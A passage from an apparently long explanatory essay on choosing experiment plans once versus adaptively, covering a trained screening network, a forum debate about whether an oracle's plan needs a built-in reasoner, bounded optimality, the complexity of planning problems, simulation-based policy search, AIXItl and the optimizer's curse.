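The search happens beforehand, on simulated experiments. In each simulation, the computer randomly draws which factors matter, how strongly, and how noisy the readings are. The network then chooses all the experiments in turn, and the computer scores the whole sequence by estimating how much it reveals about which factors matter. It adjusts the weights slightly to raise the average score across simulations. In two of the paper's three tests, training a network took 30,000 rounds of 6,000 simulated sequences each, or 180 million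 in total. A typical training run for 20 factors and 16 experiments took about 45 minutes on a powerful graphics processor.

The paper compares the trained network with an optimized fixed list, greedy selection, and an older method that repeatedly discards the least promising factors. It scores each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the method finds most of the factors that matter and wrongly flags few others. All the results come from simulations with settings based on published experiments.

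| Test | Experiments | Trained network | Fixed list | Greedy selection | Repeated discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 factors (enzyme production) | 4 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 15 factors (enzyme production) | 16 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | about 0.50 |
| 26 factors (growing blood stem cells) | 16 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Interactions among 6 factors (dissolving scrap metal) | 14 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.43 | not tested |

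The network does better than the fixed list mainly when there are fewer experiments than factors. With 15 factors, its advantage disappears with ten or more experiments. With 16 experiments, the network, the fixed list and greedy selection are indistinguishable up to 16 factors, and the network leads from 18. For interactions, where two factors have a joint effect, the network clearly leads only with six factors and a medium number of experiments. With four or eight factors, it does about as well as the fixed list.

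The paper explains this by separating information about which factors matter from information about how strongly they matter. Once we know which factors matter, a fixed list of experiments works as well as choosing each experiment using feedback, as with the scales in the weighing example. Feedback helps only in finding which factors matter, and a fixed list with enough experiments can find those too.

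In these tests, a plan chosen once, before any results, does about as well as greedy selection or better. But each network is trained for a particular number of factors and experiments, and it treats every reading as evidence about the factors it was trained on. If a contaminated bottle ruined half the readings, the network would still process them as if the factors had caused the difference.

Training may also fail to find a good plan even when the formula can express one. In a smaller test with ten factors and eight experiments, the network scored 0.276 when a penalty kept its outputs small during training. Without the penalty, it settled on almost the same experiment at every stage and scored 0.070.

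How the history was summarized also affected the results. The standard summary keeps all the information needed to update the probabilities under the paper's model, but it takes about 1,600 numbers for ten factors, and its size grows with the fourth power of the number of factors. The researchers had to stop at 26 factors because the graphics processor ran out of memory. A learned summary, which is not guaranteed to keep all of that information, scored 0.326 in the smaller test.

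### Unrolling a scientist into a tree

Simon's trial and the screening network handle the kinds of results their designers expected. Research can also produce unexpected results, which may require new ideas as well as a new experiment. This difficulty came up in a discussion of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post that paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. The post uses the hypothetical example of asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer.

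In a comment on the post, Nate Soares (so8res) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the full plan would be too big to write in advance. His example is a reasoner doing biological experiments. A written plan that replaced the reasoner would have to list a follow-up experiment for every possible result, then another for every possible result of that experiment, and so on, and the tree would soon become unmanageable.

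Soares adds that the author of a complete plan would run out of time even with unlimited paper. After a surprising result, a scientist often has to think about what it means and reorganize the concepts used to describe the problem. The author would have to do this for every result that might occur, including those that would imply a different physics, while a scientist in the laboratory does it only for the results that do occur.

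He therefore describes reasoners as a way of compressing plans. An instruction to "do some science and digest the actual results" can replace the whole tree, provided that someone or something can carry it out. On this view, an oracle asked for a difficult plan can give only four kinds of output:

- It reports that it found no plan.
- It runs out of memory and time.
- It gives a plan that involves running a reasoner in real time.
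- It asks for observations as they arrive and returns one action at a time, which people will by default be unable to interpret.

Soares considers the first two outputs useless. With the third, he says, people have to make sure that the reasoner in the plan has the right goals, and with the fourth they have to do the same for the oracle. He also doubts that the oracle would design a new reasoner from scratch, because specifying a working mind is hard. He thinks a capable reasoner is more likely to come from some more active system, which the oracle's plan could then use.

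Soares concedes it is plausible that a huge amount of fast trial and error could cure cancer without a reasoner in the plan. But he knows of no "pivotal act" (an action drastic enough to remove the danger from AI) that looks as easy.

A plan can be short even when its full tree is unmanageably large. The halving plan for the cable fits on one line, and Simon's trial can be written as four numbers. Training the screening network even involves the work that Soares describes, processing 180 million imaginary sequences of experiments to prepare for one real sequence. This takes less than an hour because a simple model covers all the possible results. Soares's argument is much stronger when a good response requires concepts that the planner doesn't have yet, because there is no such model to train on.

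Existing robot scientists fall between these cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam held competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to tell them apart, carried out the experiments and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. A later robot, Eve, applied a similar cycle to drug discovery. The instructions for such a cycle can be written before the first experiment, and they are much shorter than a tree of all possible results. But King considers it an unsolved problem how a machine can change its own language of description and invent concepts that its designers didn't specify. Soares's surprising results would require this ability.

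### Written instructions for chess

Soares uses chess as an example of a tree too large to write out. An oracle can't list every move at the start of the game, he says, so a chess program has to run again after each move by the opponent. One commenter replied that shorter instructions might be enough for a narrower task. A good coach could probably write a page of instructions that would let someone beat a weak player at least once. The commenter also thought that readable instructions might give better-than-even odds of beating a particular expert once, by exploiting unnoticed habits in that expert's play.

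A casual player disagreed, arguing that chess depends on calculating ahead and judging positions, and that a person can do neither quickly enough by following written rules. The player thought the best hope would be a list of trick openings. Others pointed to general rules that cover many positions, such as capturing toward the center. One suggested that an ideal book might teach a hundred new concepts, each as useful as those players already have, and so make up for a beginner's weaker calculation. The opposing view was that beginners would still overlook captures and that principles take practice to apply.

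The commenters also discussed whether a beginner could beat the world-class player Magnus Carlsen with a prepared book. If the book's author could predict Carlsen perfectly, the book would need only a single list of moves, which would fit on half a page.

Without perfect prediction, the book has to cover Carlsen's likely replies. One commenter calculated that if he makes the expected move 98% of the time, a line of 40 moves goes as planned only about 45% of the time. In a real opening that the commenter chose for its predictable replies, the chance fell to 20% after six moves. Carlsen could also leave the book on purpose by playing a few slightly inferior moves.

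These estimates are evidence against a book of prepared moves, which is a decision tree with most of its branches missing. They apply much less to a book of principles, which is closer to a program, and the commenters had no evidence about how good such a book could be. Soares replied that he had oversimplified. He agreed that chess plans might be compressible without a full reasoner, and that there are degrees of compression in between. He said his main concern was what kind of thinking a compressed plan contains and why running it would turn out well.

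### A plan that calls the selector

One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* proposed an even shorter chess plan, which is to make a first move, look at the board after the reply, and ask the oracle for another plan. The commenter wondered whether an oracle may give such self-referential plans. The laboratory equivalent would be a protocol with one instruction: "Send the selector all the results so far, run the experiment it names, and repeat until no runs are left."

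This protocol is the same length for two stages as for forty. The proof for replanning shows that it also has the same expected score as the best complete plan, provided the selector accounts for every remaining stage and updates its probabilities correctly. The selector never has to write out the tree, and after each result it can ignore the branches that can no longer occur.

The protocol is short only because the selector is somewhere else. If the facility had no connection to it, the laboratory would have to send the predictor and the selector along with the protocol, and the staff would need a computer to run them. They would also have to wait for a new calculation before every experiment. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* gives this delay as a reason to train a network in advance, which needs only one quick pass per experiment.

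The plan also inherits the selector's faults. If the selector is greedy, the laboratory in the two-assay example will finish with 0.5 bits instead of 1, even if it chose the protocol by comparing complete plans over the full horizon. The horizon used to choose a plan can therefore be longer than the one its selector uses.

To score this protocol, the selector has to predict its own later choices, which it can do by working backwards from the last stage. The calculation ends because every call uses up a run. If the selector could return "ask me again" without naming an experiment, the calculation might never finish.

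A laboratory that picks this protocol makes only one selection, but the protocol then calls the selector at each stage, so the selector still receives every result and decides every experiment. Forty stages take forty calls, the same work as replanning after each result, and the chosen plan now contains the feedback loop. King describes the same arrangement in self-driving laboratories, where each set of results determines which experiments the system runs next. A rule that allows only one selection therefore has little effect unless it also excludes plans that call the selector or another system that does the same job.

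The trained screening network reacts to every result but, unlike this protocol, never triggers a new search. Anyone can copy its weights before the first experiment and work out what it would do after any given history. The same is possible for the protocol that calls the selector only if the selector is also frozen in advance, because updating it halfway through changes the rest of the plan.

### The best behavior and the best program

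A plan that nobody can carry out in time is of no use to a laboratory, however high its score. Russell and Subramanian build this limit into the definition of what to look for. In their terms, a perfectly rational agent has the best complete plan $f$ of all,

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_f V(f, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $V$ is the expected score and $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent may face, with their probabilities. This definition takes no account of the machine that has to carry out the plan.

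They then define a *bounded-optimal* agent, which has the best program that a given machine $M$ can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that fit on the machine. The score depends on what the machine does while the program runs, including any delay, so a program that finds the right action too late gets the score for acting too late.

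A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian therefore distinguish *computable* behavior, which some program produces eventually, from *feasible* behavior, which some program produces on the given machine when it is needed. Perfect play under tournament rules is not feasible on a personal computer.

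In a smaller example, an agent has three procedures for making a decision. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points on average. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent then acts on the best answer it has. The slowest procedure finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time, so running it alone earns 0.21 points on average. Running the 5-second procedure alone earns 0.25, and so does running all three from fastest to slowest. With a known deadline of six seconds, the 5-second procedure would be the best choice, and with no time pressure the slowest would be. The best program therefore depends on the time available.

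The definition also clarifies the disagreement about reasoners, because it makes the need for one depend on the task and on the machine that will carry out the plan. For a hard enough task, the best program may well work out its responses as results arrive, because a table of prepared responses wouldn't fit on a real machine. The definition doesn't require this, since Russell and Subramanian deliberately judge an agent by what it does and leave open whether it reasons at all. In Simon's trial, the "machine" is a group of doctors who can count how many patients respond, and a plan with four numbers suits them well.

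When a laboratory chooses a plan in advance, the machine that searches for the plan can be much more powerful than the one that carries it out. The screening network, for example, needed a graphics processor for training but only a small calculation for each experiment. A plan that calls the selector loses this advantage, because the powerful machine has to keep running throughout the experiments.

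Under bounded optimality, a best program always exists, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

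## The computation needed to find the best plan

Russell and Subramanian can be sure that a best program exists because there are finitely many candidates. A laboratory also has to find its best plan, and the formula $\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi U(\pi)$ does not show how much computation that takes. The formula is the same whether there are three protocols to choose from or $10^{1023}$. "One argmax" means that the laboratory commits once, after a calculation that may take a second or may be too long for any computer to finish.

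Hutter notes that if an agent knows its environment completely and has finitely many possible behaviors, it could find the best policy by analyzing all of them in advance. He considers the problem trivial under these assumptions. In practice, the amount of computation depends on whether the problem's structure lets the planner avoid analyzing every behavior.

### Listing plans and working backwards

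Suppose a laboratory grows a crystal for five days. Every morning, a camera shows whether the crystal is small, medium or large, and a technician sets the furnace to warm or cool. The probabilities for the next morning depend only on the crystal's present size and the setting. The crystal starts small, and the score is its price on the sixth morning. This problem is *fully observed* because the technician always sees everything that matters for the future.

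An adaptive plan has one entry for the first day, three for the second, and 9, 27 and 81 for the next three days, for a total of 121. Each entry can be "warm" or "cool", so there are 2¹²¹ plans, or about 2.7 × 10³⁶. To score one plan, the laboratory multiplies a probability by a value for each of the three possible next sizes at each entry, which takes 363 multiplications. Scoring all the plans takes about 10³⁹ multiplications.

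Bellman's method, the backward calculation from the equality proof, starts with the fifth day. For each of the three sizes and each of the two settings, the laboratory multiplies the probability of each of the three possible final sizes by its price, which takes 18 multiplications in all. For each size, it keeps the better setting and that setting's average price. It then repeats the calculation for the fourth, third and second days, each time using the averages from the following day in place of the prices. The first day needs only six multiplications because the crystal is certain to be small, so the total is 78.

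| Method | What the laboratory goes through | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| List every adaptive plan | 2.7 × 10³⁶ plans | about 10³⁹ |
| List every plan that uses only the day and the present size | 8,192 plans | 319,488 |
| Work backwards through every history of settings and sizes | 1,555 histories | 9,330 |
| Work backwards through every day and size | 13 combinations | 78 |

Working backwards reduces the computation in two ways. First, the laboratory can choose the best setting for each history separately, as in the equality proof. This alone reduces the work to 9,330 multiplications. Second, the laboratory can merge histories. A crystal that is medium on the fourth day has the same prospects however it got there, so one calculation covers every history that leads to it. Each extra day then adds only 18 multiplications, and a plan for thirty days takes 528.

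The method still has to visit every state, and there may be a great many. Twenty crystals of different kinds sharing the furnace can be in 3²⁰ combinations of sizes, or about 3.5 billion, and each additional crystal triples the number. In *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling argue that fully observed problems can be solved efficiently in theory, but that large ones still need better practical algorithms. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, when a very short description describes a huge system, computing the best policy can provably take more than polynomial time in the length of that description.

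### How observation affects the difficulty

The two-assay laboratory never sees θ, so its problem is only *partially observed*. A laboratory that sends off a fixed list plans with no observation at all. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, work out how hard it is to find the best plan in each case. They place the problems in three standard classes:

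- *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input.
- *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one.
- *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded in the same way, however long it takes.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The yes-or-no question for planning is whether some plan reaches a given score.

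| What the planner observes | Form of the plan | Difficulty of finding the best one |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | An entry for every stage and state | P-complete |
| Part of the state | An entry for every history of observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | A fixed list | NP-complete |

With full observation, working backwards finds the best plan in polynomial time, so the problem is in P. It is also P-complete, so using many processors in parallel would probably not speed it up dramatically, though it would if nothing in the problem were random.

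With partial observation, two histories can share a calculation only if they leave the planner with the same probabilities and options. In the worst case, hardly any do, and the planner has to go through the tree one history at a time. This takes little memory, because the planner needs to store only the current history and the best totals so far at each stage, but the time grows exponentially with the number of stages.

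Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that, even after unlimited computation beforehand, there is most likely no way to carry out a best policy for every partially observed problem using polynomial memory and polynomial time per decision. A network trained before the first experiment may still be very good, but no amount of training is likely to make a small, fast network optimal for all such problems.

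Without observation, a forty-stage plan with two possible results per stage needs only forty entries instead of 1.1 trillion. It is also quick to score, since the predictor only has to carry the probability of each state forward from one stage to the next. The problem is therefore in NP. But each entry now applies to every state the system might be in at that stage, so the planner can't choose the entries separately.

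Suppose the remote facility can apply forty optional treatments to a sample, and the laboratory has to decide on all of them in advance. The sample will go to one of 200 clients, drawn at random. Each client has three wishes, such as "heated", "not dried" and "filtered", and accepts the sample if it meets at least one of them. If the laboratory knew the client, it could grant one of that client's wishes. Since it doesn't, it has to look for a list of treatments that satisfies everyone, and whether to heat the sample depends on the other 39 decisions. There are about 1.1 trillion possible lists. Checking one takes at most 600 comparisons, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such a list whenever one exists. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

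Limiting the length of an adaptive plan helps somewhat. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best small policy for a partially observed problem is complete for NP^PP, a class contained in PSPACE. Even scoring a single small policy is complete for PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. Solving a problem in PP means deciding whether the answer is yes in more than half of a possibly enormous number of cases, each of which is easy to check. A short plan can be hard to score exactly because it can still produce a huge number of histories.

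Settling for a nearly optimal plan may not help either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of partially observed problem, probably no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best. For some of them, no such algorithm exists. Greedy selection has its 63% guarantee only because adaptive submodularity rules out the hard cases.

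These results describe the hardest problems of each type, and a particular problem may be much easier. For example, the search for the faulty segment in the cable is partially observed, and there are about 10³⁰⁷⁹ adaptive plans with ten tests. But what the technician can still achieve depends only on the length of the section that contains the fault and the number of tests left. Working backwards over those two numbers takes about five million comparisons, which a laptop can do in a moment.

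### Fixing the random draws in advance

When a problem is too large to work backwards exactly, a planner can estimate a policy's score by averaging the results of many simulations. The estimate changes from one set of simulations to the next, so one policy can look better than another simply because its random draws were more favorable. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) avoids this by drawing the random numbers once and reusing them for every policy.

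The method needs a set of policies to search, a horizon, and a simulator that takes its random numbers as input. Suppose a medium crystal in a warm furnace becomes large with probability 1/3. The simulator receives a number between 0 and 1 and makes the crystal grow if the number is 1/3 or less. A *scenario* is a starting state plus one such number for each stage (or several, if the simulator needs them).

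The planner draws $m$ scenarios and runs each policy it considers through all of them. Since nothing else is random, each run has a definite total reward. The policy's estimated score is the average,

$$\hat U(\pi) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(\text{total reward of } \pi \text{ in scenario } i\big).$$

This average is an ordinary function of the policy, so the planner can maximize it with any standard method. The planner returns the policy with the highest average that the method finds. The policy still has to respond to what it observes, because it receives only the simulated state, not the random numbers.

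The search uses a few scenarios to approximate all possible sequences of events. With only one scenario, it could pick a list of furnace settings that happens to suit those five numbers and does badly otherwise. Ng and Jordan prove that if the set of policies is simple enough, a moderate number of scenarios will probably bring every policy's estimated score within ε of its true score. The chosen policy is then at most 2ε worse than the best in the set, because the estimate for the best policy can be at most ε too low and the estimate for the chosen one at most ε too high.

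The number of scenarios needed grows polynomially with the horizon, whereas an earlier method needed simulated trees that grew exponentially. The number of scenarios also grows slowly with the number of policies. If scores run from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 3,000 scenarios are enough to estimate 65,536 policies, all to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. For 65,536² policies, or about 4.3 billion, about 5,200 scenarios are enough. But a planner that tries every policy still has to run 65,536 times as many of them.

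In one test, Ng and Jordan try every policy that reacts only to the latest observation. The agent has to cross a small grid with walls. It can observe eight different arrangements of nearby walls and has four possible moves, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such policies. Surprisingly few scenarios were enough to find a good one. The guarantee is only relative to these policies, so one that remembered earlier observations might do better.

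In a harder test, the policy had to steer a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometer away. It computed the force on the handlebars and the rider's lean from 15 features, using 30 adjustable weights. The planner used 30 scenarios of 500 steps each and improved the weights in small increments. It repeated the search ten times, and each resulting policy was tested on 50 rides. The longest ride was about 1.07 kilometers. Earlier work with the same simulator had reported routes of about 7 kilometers, and 1.7 kilometers in its best single trial.

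The planner chose the policy once, using scores that covered hundreds of steps. But it also rewarded progress toward the goal at every step, so the search didn't have to estimate the value of early moves only from arrival at the goal.

### Optimizing all branches of a sampled tree

Jiang and colleagues also fix their random draws in the one-shot trees they use to search for a function's highest point. Their method takes the data so far, the number of stages to look ahead, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a bell curve of the function's possible values at every point the planner might query.

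Let $v(x \mid D)$ be the average amount by which a query at $x$ will improve on the best value in the data $D$. The planner represents the possible results of the first query by $m$ sampled values. Each is the center of the bell curve at $x$ plus a fixed multiple of its spread, so it shifts smoothly when $x$ changes. If $D_j$ is the data after the $j$-th sampled result, looking two stages ahead means solving

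$$\max_{x} \Big\{ v(x \mid D) + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{x_j} v(x_j \mid D_j) \Big\}.$$

Done literally, this requires $m$ separate searches for the second query every time the planner tries a different first query. But each sampled result has its own second query, so the planner can move all the maxima to the front:

$$\max_{x,\, x_1, \dots, x_m} \Big\{ v(x \mid D) + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} v(x_j \mid D_j) \Big\}.$$

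This step reverses the exchange used in the equality proof. The planner can now improve all the queries together by following the slope of a single function, and it outputs the first query.

Choosing the whole plan at once doesn't make the tree smaller. Jiang and colleagues use ten sampled results after the first query, five after the second and three after the third. Looking two stages ahead therefore involves 11 queries, three stages 61 and four stages 211. The solution is approximate because these few results stand for a continuous range, and because the optimizer may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

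The tests run the search 100 times on each of nine artificial functions that are hard to maximize. The score is the fraction of the gap between the best starting value and the true maximum that the search closes.

| Method | Stages ahead | Average score | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate improvement | 1 | 0.576 | 1.2 |
| Full tree | 2 | 0.725 | 7.2 |
| Full tree | 3 | 0.747 | 39.5 |
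| Full tree | 4 | 0.753 | 197.7 |
| One sampled result at each stage | 4 | 0.761 | 17.5 |
| One query, then a fixed list for each sampled result | 12 | 0.763 | 15.6 |

Most of the benefit comes from looking two stages ahead instead of one. After that, each extra stage takes about five times as long and adds little. On one function, all three full trees scored lower than the rule that looks only at the immediate improvement.

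Jiang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the small gains. The optimizer may not be solving the larger problems well enough, or looking further ahead may rely too much on a model that is often inaccurate. Some of their evidence points to the optimizer. They found that results improved dramatically when the optimizer started from the previous tree's solution. Of the methods in the table that look ahead more than two stages, the two that need the least computation also scored highest, and they have far fewer variables to optimize. One of them plans everything after the next query as fixed lists, which should put it at a disadvantage, but it needs so little computation that it can look twelve stages ahead.

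### Improving a policy by gradient

A neural network can stay the same size as stages are added, unlike a tree of simulated results, which grows with every stage. Shen and Huan improve their network by *policy gradient*, repeatedly changing its weights in the direction that raises the estimated score.

The planner supplies the number of experiments, the starting probabilities of the unknown quantity, a simulator of the readings and a score. It starts with arbitrary weights $w$ and then repeats four steps:

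1. It draws a value of the unknown and simulates a whole sequence of experiments with the current policy, adding small random changes to the settings so that the search tries alternatives. It does this many times.
2. It computes the total score of every sequence.
3. It trains a second network to estimate $Q(h_t, \xi)$, the expected remaining score if the laboratory runs experiment $\xi$ after the history $h_t$ and then follows the current policy.
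4. It uses the second network to work out how to change the weights of the first, and takes a small step in that direction.

The direction in the last step is

$$\nabla_w U(w) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\Big[ \nabla_w \pi_w(h_t)\; \nabla_{\xi} Q(h_t, \xi)\big|_{\xi = \pi_w(h_t)} \Big].$$

The first factor in the brackets is how the next experiment's settings would change with the weights, and the second is how the rest of the score would change with those settings. Since $Q$ includes all the later stages, the policy can learn to choose settings that give a poor first reading but make the later ones better. The formula works for settings that vary continuously, such as a position or a signal strength, but it wouldn't apply directly to a choice between assays A and B.

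The output is a fixed policy that needs no further search. Its quality depends on a limited number of simulated sequences, a second network that only estimates the remaining score, and a search that moves step by step from its starting point. Shen and Huan warn that without enough variation in the simulated settings, the search can get stuck at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

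Scoring a sequence can also take a lot of computation, because the laboratory has to work out what it would know about the unknown quantities at the end. Shen and Huan do this on a grid with 50 points per unknown. With four unknowns, that makes 6.25 million points, so during training they use 20 per unknown, or 160,000 in total.

The method was tested on a problem with a known exact solution, in which an unknown number is measured twice and the wrong final variance is penalized. After 100 updates with 1,000 simulated sequences each, the policy scored 0.775, with a standard error of 0.006. The best possible score is 0.783, so the difference could be due to chance and the approximate grid. The result shows the search can find the right settings, but it is weak evidence that the method learns to use feedback, because a fixed pair of settings is also optimal in this problem.

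### Running every program up to a given length

All these methods save computation by searching a restricted set of plans or following a gradient. Hutter's AIXItl, a version of his ideal agent that can run on a computer, instead considers every program up to $l$ bits long that takes at most $t$ steps to choose an action.

Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn from then on. An overestimate could get a program's action chosen, so before the first cycle AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs it proves never overestimate their true expected reward, as defined by Hutter's universal mixture of environments. In every cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far and carries out the action with the highest estimate.

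The time per cycle is on the order of

$$2^{l} \cdot t,$$

because there are about $2^l$ programs to run. If each took a billionth of a second, running all the programs of 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years for a single action. A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of text. The one-line instruction for the cable, "test the middle joint of the section that still contains the fault", has 66 characters, or 528 bits in a standard encoding, and there are about 10¹⁵⁹ texts of that length.

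The search for proofs takes even longer, on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps for proofs of $l_P$ bits. A proof about a program is usually much longer than the program itself. AIXItl runs this search only once, but Hutter admits that the search limits the practical value of the time bound.

AIXItl is guaranteed to always claim at least as much reward as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The guarantee doesn't cover a program that acts well but whose claimed reward is low or can't be proved. AIXItl may also switch programs between cycles, and the new program may be unable to continue the previous one's strategy. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game in the middle.

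AIXItl itself is a short program, because an instruction to try everything and take the best is easy to write. Its length grows only with the logarithm of these limits. Hutter says that his theory has reduced the problem of artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions". He expects that removing the factor $2^l$ without losing generality will be very difficult.

### When the search is incomplete

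The equality between choosing once and choosing step by step assumes that the selector finds the best plan. When computing time is limited, choosing again after each result can work better, even with a perfect predictor. Before the first of forty stages, the selector has to divide its computing time among all the histories that might occur. If each stage has two possible results, only one in 1,024 of the plan's original branches is still possible after ten stages, and the selector can use all its time on the branches that remain. When Jiang and colleagues use their trees to look four stages ahead, they optimize 211 queries, carry out one and start again.

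A laboratory that has to choose once gets only the best plan its search finds. Suppose the selector in the two-assay example has time to score only nine of the 27 plans, picked at random. There is a one in three chance that these include the best plan, which scores 1 bit. Otherwise, the best plan it can find scores 0.5 bits, so the chosen plan scores about 0.67 bits on average. Random sampling is much less useful with ten assays and ten stages, because a billion samples from $10^{1023}$ plans would almost certainly miss the best one.

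A search that improves a plan by changing one entry at a time can fail even on the small example. The entries are the first run, the second run after a 0, and the second run after a 1. Suppose the search starts with "run A, then run B", which scores 0.5 bits, and keeps a change only if it raises the score. No single change does, so the search stops there. Reaching the winning plan requires changing the first run to C and also changing one of the later entries. The search could do this in two steps if it also accepted changes that leave the score the same.

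The selector in this example scores every candidate over the full horizon, so it would rank the winning plan first if that plan were among the candidates. Similarly, a selector may score forty-stage protocols correctly and give full credit for a calibration that only helps thirty stages later. But if its search never reaches a protocol with that calibration, the laboratory will get a plan without it. A wider search would help, but it also gives the selector more chances to pick a plan that the predictor overrates.

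## How errors in the predictor affect a choice among many plans

The equality between choosing a whole plan at once and planning step by step applies to predicted scores. If the predictor is wrong, the selector picks the plan with the highest predicted score, but that plan may rank first because of an error. Suppose two protocols are each worth 0.5 bits, and the predictor gives one of them 0.6 and the other 0.4. The errors average to zero, but the laboratory carries out only the first protocol, so it expects 0.6 bits and gets 0.5.

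### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens in general. Someone who takes a set of estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85.

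For $N$ equally good plans, the expected overestimate is the average size of the largest error. If each error $\varepsilon_i$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then for any positive number $t$,

$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t \max_i \varepsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t\varepsilon_i}\big] \;=\; N e^{\,t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

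The first step holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is no greater than their sum. Taking logarithms and choosing the best value of $t$, which is $\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \varepsilon_i\big] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}.$$

| Candidates | Number | Expected overestimate is at most |
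|---|---|---|
| Smith and Winkler's options | 3 | 1.5σ |
| Adaptive plans in the two-assay example | 27 | 2.6σ |
| Fixed lists with ten experiments and ten stages | 10¹⁰ | 6.8σ |
| Adaptive plans with ten experiments, two results and ten stages | 10¹⁰²³ | 68.6σ |

With three options, the limit is well above the true average of 0.85σ. With 10¹⁰ independent errors, the true average is only about 5% below the limit.

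Each extra stage roughly squares the number of adaptive plans, so two extra stages roughly double the limit if σ stays the same. For fixed lists, the limit grows only with the square root of the number of stages.

An overestimate causes a loss only when it lifts a worse plan above a better one. If all the plans are equally good, the laboratory is disappointed but couldn't have chosen better. In the two-assay example, the best plan is worth 1 bit and the twelve runners-up are worth 0.5 bits each. If σ is 0.1 bits, the chance that at least one runner-up scores higher than the best plan is about 0.2%. If σ is 0.5 bits, each runner-up has a 24% chance of scoring higher. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, likewise report that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart.

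The usual remedy is to adjust the scores before comparing them. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post about the 2006 paper, notes that the paper uses hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate toward a typical value and pulls harder on less accurate estimates. Suppose plans are typically worth 0 points, with a standard deviation of 1. A plan that scores 2 with an error of σ = 2 should count as 0.4, while a plan that scores 1 with σ = 0.5 should count as 0.8, so the second plan is the better choice despite its lower score. If the starting assumptions are right, the adjusted score of the chosen plan is correct on average, however many plans there are. But the laboratory has to know how inaccurate each score is likely to be.

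### Correlated and bounded errors

The 68.6σ limit is an upper bound, and the value in practice is usually much lower. One reason is that the predictor's errors are correlated across plans. If the predictor overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Only the part of the error that differs between plans affects the choice, so when every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.99, the limit falls to 6.9σ.

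A predictor's errors may also come from a few mistaken assumptions. Suppose the laboratory is unsure only about the accuracy of its ten assays, and small errors in these ten numbers affect each score in proportion. Each plan's score error is then a weighted sum of the same ten independent errors, with weights that depend on how much the plan relies on each assay. The expected overestimate is therefore at most σ√10, about 3.2σ, even with 10¹⁰²³ plans.

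Averaging also helps by making σ smaller. A ten-stage adaptive plan with two results per stage can produce 1,024 complete histories. If these are equally likely and the predictor makes a separate error about the value of each, the error in the plan's score is 1/32 as large as the error for a single history. The expected overestimate is then at most 2.1 times the single-history error, which is still about ten times the corresponding limit of 0.21 for fixed lists.

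Many scores also have a fixed range. If σ were 0.1 bits, the formula would allow an overestimate of 6.9 bits, but a laboratory that has only 1 bit to learn cannot overestimate a plan by more than 1 bit.

Heavy-tailed errors are worse than normally distributed ones because extreme values are much more common. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) distinguishes scores that are bounded, thin-tailed like the normal distribution, or heavy-tailed. If the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls only as $1/x^3$, the largest of 10¹⁰ independent errors will be thousands of times the typical one.

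### Ranking more answers with an imperfect score

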